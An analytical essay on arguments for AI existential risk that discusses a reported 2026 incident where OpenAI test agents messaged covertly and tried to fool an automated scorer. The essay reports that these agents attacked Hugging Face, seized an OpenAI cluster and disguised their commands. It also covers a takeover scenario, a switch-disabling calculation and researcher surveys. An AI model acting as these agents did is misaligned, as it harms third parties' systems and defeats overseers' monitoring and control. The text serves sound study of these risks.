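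The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent software with a known flaw and told it to use only that flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves came from those 198.

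Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software tool. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the task. But they had read a paper about the test, and the reasoning they wrote out before acting assumed that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had cheated. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked in order to fool it. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

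OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by handing in the text, so the attack gained them nothing.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers. The investigators concluded that getting information about the scorer was the stronger motive, though the two overlapped. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. AI software classified the agents and nobody had time to check the results closely, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

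Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate. One of its teams had noticed the agents' messaging and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled an outage the agents caused in early July did not understand what was happening. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several such missed signals.

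### The premises against the evidence

People who doubt the first premise usually argue that different abilities don't necessarily develop together. A system can be superb at writing code and poor at judgement, and it may stay that way. METR's investigation is an example. The investigators had more material than they could read, so they gave much of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that made up about 5% of the attackers. Although the model could help break into a company, it made errors in analysing what had happened that the investigators think a reasonable human researcher would have avoided.

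People who argue that AI poses an existential risk can reply that their argument doesn't require a system that is good at everything. Kasirzadeh notes that some of them base it on AI with extreme but narrow abilities, and hacking is a plausible example. But controlling computers doesn't by itself give a system control of factories or armies, and less alarmed researchers think the physical world and its institutions would slow such a system down a great deal.

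The second premise usually rests on the orthogonality thesis, popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It holds that a system's intelligence and its ultimate goal are independent, so a brilliant system could have a terrible or pointless goal. But this shows only that bad goals are possible. Companies train their models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which should make goals close to human ones more likely. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that the first premise needs intelligence in a broad sense, while orthogonality holds only for a narrow sense, skill at reaching a given goal. A system intelligent enough in the broad sense to outwit humanity should also be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.

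Yudkowsky and Soares answer that rewarding good behaviour doesn't determine which goal produces it. Evolution favoured people who liked sugar because sugar contained energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain none. As for Müller and Cannon's argument, a system can ask the question, answer it correctly and carry on anyway. Many of the July agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, but still joined in. One stopped after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused, including one that wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't."

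The agents pursued a passing score by means OpenAI had forbidden, and not because they failed to understand. Their goal wasn't very alien, since it was close to what OpenAI had asked for. Their behavior is clear evidence of misalignment, but it supports the second premise only in Bengio's moderate form.

A numerical example illustrates the third premise, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 72%, but spending a little time disabling the switch raises that to 88%. The calculation doesn't depend on the task, so disabling the switch helps whether the system is making paperclips, as in Bostrom's famous example, or proving a theorem.

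The calculation assumes that the system's only goal is to finish its task. If its designers add a penalty for touching the switch that outweighs a gain of 16 percentage points in the chance of success, the system will leave the switch alone. Most tasks people give AI also take only a few hours, which leaves little reason to gather power and resources first. The reply is that the penalty would have to cover every way of interfering, including those the designers haven't thought of, and that training can only punish interference that someone detects.

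The July evidence for the premise is mixed. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a broader interest in getting credentials and infrastructure, as the premise predicts. But several agents gave up their runs so that others could learn something about the scorer, sometimes after pressure from other agents. One reasoned that sacrifice was "rational" because its own chances were already near zero. These sacrifices are consistent with the theory, in which survival is only a means to something else. They aren't reassuring, though, since switching off one agent achieves little if a hundred others carry on with its project.

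People also disagree about whether correction would fail. Rodney Brooks and others expect plenty of chances to get AI right, because weak systems will misbehave first and engineers will fix the problems they see. Yudkowsky and Soares think lessons from systems too weak to defeat humanity won't carry over to the first system strong enough to do so. They argue that there would be no second attempt if that system went wrong.

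Brooks's side can draw support from the incident. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the current version of that software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT can cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, done after it knew what to look for, but they suggest ordinary precautions would have prevented most of what happened.

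However, OpenAI had those precautions and didn't use them in a test of hacking ability. If the hundredfold reduction applied evenly to 700 attackers, seven would remain, and one agent was enough to start the main message board.

METR's most worrying finding for the fourth premise is that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent at some point appeared to run one command while actually running another. The tampering was small in scale, and where agents gave a reason, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But people would read the same transcripts, and METR can't rule out that it missed subtler cases.

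### How close this was to a takeover

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Stuart Russell went further, telling an audience in November that "significant loss of control events" are already happening and that OpenAI had lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The article also reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

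Under that definition, the incident arguably counts as loss of control for the days when nobody at OpenAI knew what was happening. It does not count if loss of control means people can no longer stop a system, because OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the agents once they noticed. Some agents waited when they found that their stolen credentials no longer worked. It seems fairest to say that the agents took unsanctioned action on a very large scale and that OpenAI temporarily lost control of some of its own computers.

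Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, she wrote, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be able to do within six months. They weaken the systems that might detect it and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the hidden operation in effect controls the development of future systems. The agents could then also seize power over any governments and armies that depend on those systems.

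Cotra was comparing tendencies such as scale, cooperation and deceptiveness, and on those the jump from earlier cases is large. But "50% of the way" has no clear meaning when nobody knows the total distance or whether each later step is possible. The July agents had not begun the first of those steps. Cotra herself says they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. One commenter on her essay suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description for software that was trying too hard to finish its task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, had a similar impression and told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

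The investigation also left out the evidence that would matter most to her argument. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the period began on 26 June but agrees that it ended on 13 July. The investigation therefore didn't cover the following week, when agents took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure, the event Russell cites. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

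The incident is not direct evidence about extinction. The agents damaged no physical equipment and hurt nobody, and going from hacking a server to killing everyone would take abilities and aims they didn't show. But the advocates can fairly cite the incident as a counterexample to an old objection to their argument, that AI systems only do what somebody tells them to.

Later incidents add more detail than severity. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents the impossible task of obtaining the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the real problem set, and looking for administrators' passwords. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and returned to the real one. This account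 comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of BleepingComputer's reporting, and Epoch could not confirm which model was involved. Because the agents had orders not to give up, the case is weaker evidence of what AI does unprompted. It does suggest that combining an impossible task with great persistence reliably produces this behaviour, which engineers can work on.

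On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to protect models against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. If so, training meant to make the model safer also taught it something unintended, which Yudkowsky and Soares say tends to happen in training.

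Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a more capable swarm of this kind could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports. Even if this happened, it would be an economic disaster that people could recover from.

### Harm that builds up

The July incident doesn't support Jonathan Haidt's concerns about attention and childhood, because both can deteriorate without an AI agent escaping. Kasirzadeh's paper gives reformers like him a different way to connect those concerns to existential risk.

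She calls the usual scenario decisive, because the catastrophe comes in an abrupt, large-scale event. In the accumulative scenario, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this with climate change, where each emission seems trivial.

Her argument starts with harms that AI ethics researchers already study. Fake evidence and personalised propaganda make people easier to manipulate and less willing to believe the truth. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, who resist, and the governments respond with more surveillance, which further weakens democratic institutions. Automation moves income from workers to a few companies. A country can survive any one of these harms, but each weakens something it would need in an emergency, such as agreement on basic facts or trust in officials.

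Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. After years of fabricated news, people don't believe what their governments tell them, so nobody can organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

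An invented example illustrates the logic. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of size 10. AI-related harms lower that capacity by 1 point a year, and repairs such as new laws and better security restore 0.4 points a year. After ten years, the country can absorb a shock of only 4, so a blackout of size 6, which it would once have survived, now makes it collapse, even if AI did not cause the blackout.

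Historians will object that civilisations have collapsed many times and humanity is still here. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier societies were much less connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a fair point about how a crisis spreads, but the world recovered from the pandemic, which suggests that connected societies can survive a very large shock.

Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that existing AI can be a risk factor, meaning that it makes some other catastrophe more likely, by changing who holds power and degrading the information people rely on. For example, if the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war this century were 2%, and faked videos and paralysed governments raised it to 2.5%, AI would have added half a percentage point of existential risk,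 even though nuclear weapons would cause the deaths. This claim is more modest than Kasirzadeh's and easier to defend, because it relies on a catastrophe that is already widely accepted as possible, but it is difficult to show that AI actually increases the risk.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a third gradual path, which doesn't require a crash. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions can drift away from human interests while the economy keeps growing. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less to fear from a strike. Culture could drift in the same way if AI produces most of what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues think this could follow from present trends and incentives, without any single breakthrough.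 *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path with a worse outcome, in which people who have lost their jobs to AI can't afford what they need to survive.

An obvious objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that somebody would still own the machines. Rule by a few hundred shareholders would be terrible, but humans would still be in control, and other humans might overthrow them. The argument therefore requires the owners to lose influence too, perhaps because any owner who insisted on making the decisions personally would fall behind competitors who let AI make them.

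| Path | Who describes it | What AI does | Needs AI with goals of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yudkowsky and Soares, Bengio | Resists correction and takes over | Yes |
| Accumulative risk | Kasirzadeh | Weakens society until a shock causes collapse | No |
| Risk factor | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Makes another catastrophe more likely | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Kulveit and colleagues | Replaces people until institutions no longer serve them | No |

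### A society that recovers

A hard case for the accumulative idea is a hypothetical country that has everything the reformers fear and then recovers. Half the population hates the other half, teenagers spend seven hours a day on addictive apps, and most people believe nothing they read. A disputed election ends in riots, which frighten enough people that parliament limits the apps and the parties agree on new election rules. Twenty years later, trust is back to where it was. It is hard to say whether that country ever faced an existential risk.

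People in a country that recovers from polarization have certainly suffered, and the polarization may have been as bad as in any country that collapses, but the harm isn't permanent. Harm of this kind becomes existential only if it destroys a society's ability to repair itself and no other society is left to recover or to help. The second condition is hard to meet, because the ruin of one country, however severe, isn't enough.

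A small change to the model makes the first condition more precise. Courts, newspapers and parliaments repair the damage, but the harms also weaken them. So in the changed model, repairs each year restore a tenth of the country's remaining capacity, while harms still remove 1 point. At a capacity of 10, the two balance. If a crisis cuts capacity to 8, repairs restore only 0.8 points in the first year, so capacity falls to 7.8, then to 7.58 the year after, and reaches zero after about 17 years.

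Suppose parliament can pass a law that cuts the annual harm from 1 to 0.7. If the law takes effect after four years, capacity is still about 7.07, repairs slightly outpace the harm, and the country recovers. After five years, capacity is about 6.78 and the same law is too late. The country would look nearly the same in both years, and a survey of polarization could not show whether the law would still lead to recovery.

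The trouble with the concept as it stands is that only a society's later collapse or recovery shows whether the harms had accumulated past the threshold. Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to later work, and says it is still an open question which warning signs would show that a society was close to one. She claims only that AI could cause a catastrophe in this way, so no recovery could refute her claim.

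The accumulative account can be put in a form that evidence could count against. In *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues describe how systems such as lakes and climates tend to recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If AI is weakening societies in the same way, countries that use it heavily should be taking longer to recover from ordinary shocks such as blackouts, bank failures and disputed elections. If their recovery times stayed the same or shortened over ten or fifteen years while AI spread, that would be strong evidence against the account. Slower recovery would support it only weakly, because many other things can weaken a country.

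Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. are wrong to include only feedback that makes matters worse and to describe societies sliding towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. In practice, people organise, go on strike, vote and sue. The lawsuits against Meta and Australia's age limit for social media are corrective responses of this kind, though the age limit has worked poorly so far.

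He overstates this a little. The citizens in Kasirzadeh's scenario resist surveillance, though their resistance only brings more of it, and she draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries. But she gives no reason why the overall trend must be downward, and the small model's result depends entirely on that trend.

Jedlička still expects conflict over AI to be a separate danger to society, because people act on what they think is happening. A small example came in November, when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and America's aviation regulator. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, said on television that a contact of his suspected superintelligence was the cause. Investigators blamed a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK. If enough people had believed the superintelligence explanation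 and rushed to withdraw their money, there would have been a real panic, whatever the cause of the outages.

### Why both camps resist the merger

If the accumulative account is right, a campaigner against addictive feeds is already working on existential risk, and doesn't have to believe that AI will ever develop goals of its own. Haidt's "decline of humanity" would fit this account quite well if the decline proved permanent. Kasirzadeh hopes the account will bring the two sides together, since it treats the harms ethics researchers document as possible early stages of the catastrophe safety researchers fear.

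Reformers who take this route would need evidence that social technologies weaken whole societies. The experiments on feeds and polarization don't provide it, because they tested individuals.

Many existential-risk advocates don't want gradual social harms counted as existential risks. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes slow accumulation. There is also a practical reason for the exclusion, even if the definition is only a choice of words. Many problems weaken society a little, from bad schools to high rents, and a definition of existential risk that included them all would give nobody a reason to work on AI first. The two kinds of harm also call for different work. Someone who expects AI agents to take over an AI company wants that company's training runs guarded, and better rules for Instagram wouldn't help. Geoffrey Hinton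 said in a 2023 television interview that Kasirzadeh cites that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

That remark helps explain why present-harm critics are wary too. On the accumulative account, discrimination matters more if it contributes to a collapse, and a critic can reasonably refuse to argue on those terms. When an automated system wrongly cuts off a woman's benefits, her complaint against the agency that uses it would be just as strong if civilisation were certain to survive. Kasirzadeh adds that some people in AI ethics distrust the philosophies popular among existential-risk advocates, such as longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

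## What surveys of AI researchers can show

Harris and Raskin opened "The AI Dilemma" with Harris's claim that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because we can't control AI. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Harris then asks the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who made it gave a 10% chance that everybody on it would go down.

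Harris repeated the figure on NBC, on his podcast and in an opinion piece for The New York Times, according to Weiss-Blatt's article in Techdirt. He also promoted the talk on Twitter with a picture of a crashed aeroplane. The figure comes from a real survey, but the survey's question was slightly different and fairly few people answered it.

### Where the half comes from

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, contacted about 4,271 people for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. All of them had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The group received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. It gave many of the questions only to random subsets of respondents, to cover more topics without lengthening the questionnaire.

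One of these questions asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 162 answers was 10%, so 81 people, about 2% of those AI Impacts contacted, gave 10% or more. Melanie Mitchell, who argued against Bengio in the June 2023 debate, pointed out how few people this was. Weiss-Blatt objected that Harris had presented these 81 people as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members.

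Of the 4,271 people, 3,533 never replied, and another 576 replied but didn't answer this question, mostly because AI Impacts hadn't given it to them. Of the 162 who did answer, 81 gave a figure below 10% and 81 gave 10% or higher. Nobody knows what the others would have said, so it would be just as wrong to say that only 2% of researchers see at least a 10% risk.

The low response rate creates much more uncertainty than the small number of answers. If the 162 who answered were a random draw from the people willing to respond, the true share of that group who would say 10% or more would probably lie between 42% and 58%. But 83% of the people contacted did not answer. The share among everyone contacted would be about 9% if all of them would have answered below 10%, and about 91% if all of them would have said 10% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires evidence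 about who doesn't respond.

Answers to another question in the same survey support Harris more firmly. AI Impacts asked people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Of the 559 respondents, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and a quarter gave it no chance.

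"Half" was therefore a reasonable description of the people who replied. But Harris described authors at two conferences as "AI researchers", and he shortened "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to extinction. The second change matters more, because the survey's 10% includes outcomes in which people survive but no longer decide anything. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, grants in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents put on literal extinction. She adds that some of them wrote in other risks.

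Harris also used the question with the higher median. When AI Impacts asked a different group of 149 people about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, the median was 5%. The general risk can't be smaller than the risk from failure to control AI, because it includes that risk. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace called the higher median "weirdly more" and suggested that the discrepancy might have arisen because different people answered the two questions.

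### The objections and the larger surveys

In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey with authors from six publication venues and received 2,778 responses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results alongside those from 2022. The complaint about 81 people mostly does not apply to this larger survey.

| Survey and question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
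|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, extinction or disempowerment from AI | 149 | 5% | At most half |
| 2022, the same from failure to control AI | 162 | 10% | At least half |
| 2022, "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| 2023, extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| 2023, the same from failure to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 2023, extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
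| 2023, "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| 2024, three extinction questions combined | 1,489 | 10% | 51% |

AI Impacts answers its critics mainly by pointing to this consistency. Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two of the four questions, and the median answer to each question was 5% or 10%. Weiss-Blatt also complained that no peer-reviewed journal had published the 2022 results, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has since published them.

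Weiss-Blatt's objection about money is harder to answer. AI Impacts has received funds from organisations concerned about existential risk, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was its fiscal sponsor, which meant handling its money. She compares this to an anti-vaccine campaigner doing research on vaccine safety. Grace replies that she has found it easy to fund such work, and that AI Impacts spends much of the money paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The funders' interests probably do more to explain why AI Impacts asked thousands of people about extinction than why those people answered as they did.

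Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also criticized the choice of questions. He was one of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take part in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer" and that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, where present-harm critics are most likely to publish.

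Dietterich's refusal shows how the results could be biased. If researchers who think the subject is silly tend to decline, those who respond will be more worried on average than the field as a whole. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by describing the survey in its invitation as being about "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 responded, and 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions.

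Its best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm, yet their median was also 5%. This makes it hard to believe that people already worried about AI produced the headline figure. But it also supports Dietterich's other point, because a researcher who has barely thought about the subject and answers 5% is making a first guess. Grace says people who have thought about it a lot give similar or slightly higher numbers, so more thought doesn't seem to remove the worry, but it doesn't make people agree either.

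The consistency across wordings also means less than it seems to, because all four questions ask for a percentage and mention extinction. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, one group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that researchers have observed this effect only once, as far as she knows, and that someone who means 0.0001% would surely write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. She has a point, but an effect that large deserves a second test before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

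Question wording certainly affects the respondents' other forecasts. In 2023 their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are almost 70 years apart.

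AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median probability given was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three extinction questions, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%.

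The median could have doubled without much change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few respondents change their minds. The share of answers at 10% or more rose by four or five percentage points, from about 47% across the three extinction questions in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The 2024 answers predate the attack on Hugging Face by 19 months, so they don't show what researchers thought after it.

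People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive progress. Including more company staff might therefore raise the estimates. Company staff know the newest systems better, but they also have more at stake. In a series of filmed interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

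### One greatest worry

At about the same time, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers a very different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It was one of several questions in a survey conducted in the summer of 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint server, including scientists and social scientists who study or use AI in other fields. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 4,260 completed surveys.

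Only 3.4% of the 3,718 written answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came up most often, in 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a "corrective" to the emphasis on speculative, long-term risks.

The sample is large, but the response rate was low. The UCL team reports 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while AI Impacts reports 4%, counting only those in the final analysis. AI Impacts has a rival survey and isn't neutral, but its figure is the right one to use with the sample size because both count the people whose answers were analyzed.

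The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It put worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) in separate categories, though some of those answers might describe the same fear. Together, the four categories cover somewhere between 4% and about 10% of people, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

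No single worry dominated the answers. Bias, a central concern of present-harm critics, got 4.5%, privacy got 4.0%, and existential risk got 3.4%. A low figure for existential risk doesn't show that the other researchers dismiss it, just as the figure for bias doesn't show that 95% of them think biased software is harmless.

The UCL and AI Impacts results can both be true, because a person can think something has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more about something else. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance that AI will eventually destroy or disempower humanity, but worries more about fake videos, which she is almost certain will distort elections within five years. AI Impacts would count her among those who gave at least 10%, and the UCL team would count her under misinformation. If 50 of 100 researchers gave at least 10% and only three of the 100 named existential risk as their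 greatest worry, at least 47 of the 50 did not name it.

AI Impacts found the same pattern in its own 2023 survey when it asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who chose "extreme concern".

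In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews asked the same 103 researchers both kinds of question. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. When asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use, more than chose any other danger. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that the two kinds of result don't contradict each other.

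Timing probably explains part of the difference. Stuart Russell describes a problem in which an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% of AI Impacts' respondents called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Existential-risk advocates think the danger should be a priority now, so neither the 51% nor the 3% measures the share of researchers who are advocates.

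O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for probabilities, because this treats researchers as if they had special access to the future. The objection seems fair when a newspaper prints only the median. But their own question has a similar limit, since it can't show whether the other 97% consider extinction impossible, unlikely or just less pressing. They infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", which is a lot to conclude from answers about a single worry.

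### Why experts disagree

More than half of the people AI Impacts asked in 2023 thought that public concern about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that some experts are unconcerned because they misunderstand, or have never read, the research on AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.)

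Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 9% worked on AI safety. Their answers fell into two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always switch it off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. These beliefs closely match the disputed third and fourth premises of the argument for loss of control.

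Respondents in different clusters still agreed on some things. Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Some must have held both views, which are compatible because a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to guard against it.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the idea behind the third premise. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. Those who knew less about it were more likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Field infers that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it.

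The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run in the other direction, because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample probably strengthen the correlation, because they knew the ideas best and were the most worried. Many of them had come from the same fellowship as Field.

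Field's own experiment counts somewhat against the explanation. He randomly gave people one of four short texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by Russell and a *Wired* article that avoided the subject of existential risk. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, reading Russell's summary should have reduced it. People became slightly more worried, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The test was weak, because the reading took only a few minutes and just 87 people got that far, so the explanation remains possible but has little support.

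### Why 10% is not a failure rate

Aircraft engineers can base their estimates of crash risk on tests of parts, records of earlier flights and accident investigations. If they estimated that a plane would crash on 10% of its flights and it then landed safely 44 times in a row, they would have to admit they were wrong, because such a run would have less than a 1% chance of happening if they were right. AI researchers have no comparable record against which to check their estimates of existential risk. Humanity's survival so far fits a 10% risk from future AI about as well as a 0.1% risk, because the systems in question don't exist yet.

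Harris's comparison also covers a different time span from the survey, since a passenger cares about one flight and the question he cited had no time limit. It likens the respondents to the people building the plane, but most of those who answered AI Impacts' questions work on AI in general and not on the few systems that might become dangerous.

The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues summarize, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before the event began. The questions weren't identical, and the Harvard audience chose to come, but engineers working from the same crash records wouldn't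 produce estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Harris could reply that a passenger doesn't need an exact failure rate to decide not to fly. If half the engineers gave a 10% chance of a crash and a quarter said a crash was impossible, a sensible passenger would conclude that the engineers didn't understand their plane and would want it inspected. Grace defends the surveys similarly. She says the researchers' guesses are unreliable as forecasts, but refute the comforting belief that nobody who works in AI is worried and justify a more serious investigation.

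Instead of surveying opinion, researchers can count how often AI agents in a particular test attack systems they were told to leave alone, and repeat the count after engineers change the safeguards. This gives real failure rates, but only for misbehaviour in that test. Estimating the probability of extinction from them still depends on the disputed premises about what more capable systems could do and whether people could stop them.

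## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Present-harm critics want governments, journalists and researchers to deal first with the harms AI already causes. Many also hold the distraction hypothesis, but someone can want discrimination dealt with first and still doubt that talk of extinction gets in the way.

### The critics' case

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied within days to the pause letter, which had cited their 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots". In the reply, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023), they argued that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They wrote that companies exploit workers and take other people's data to build products that enrich a few, that synthetic text and images pollute what everyone reads, and that a handful of people are gaining too much power.

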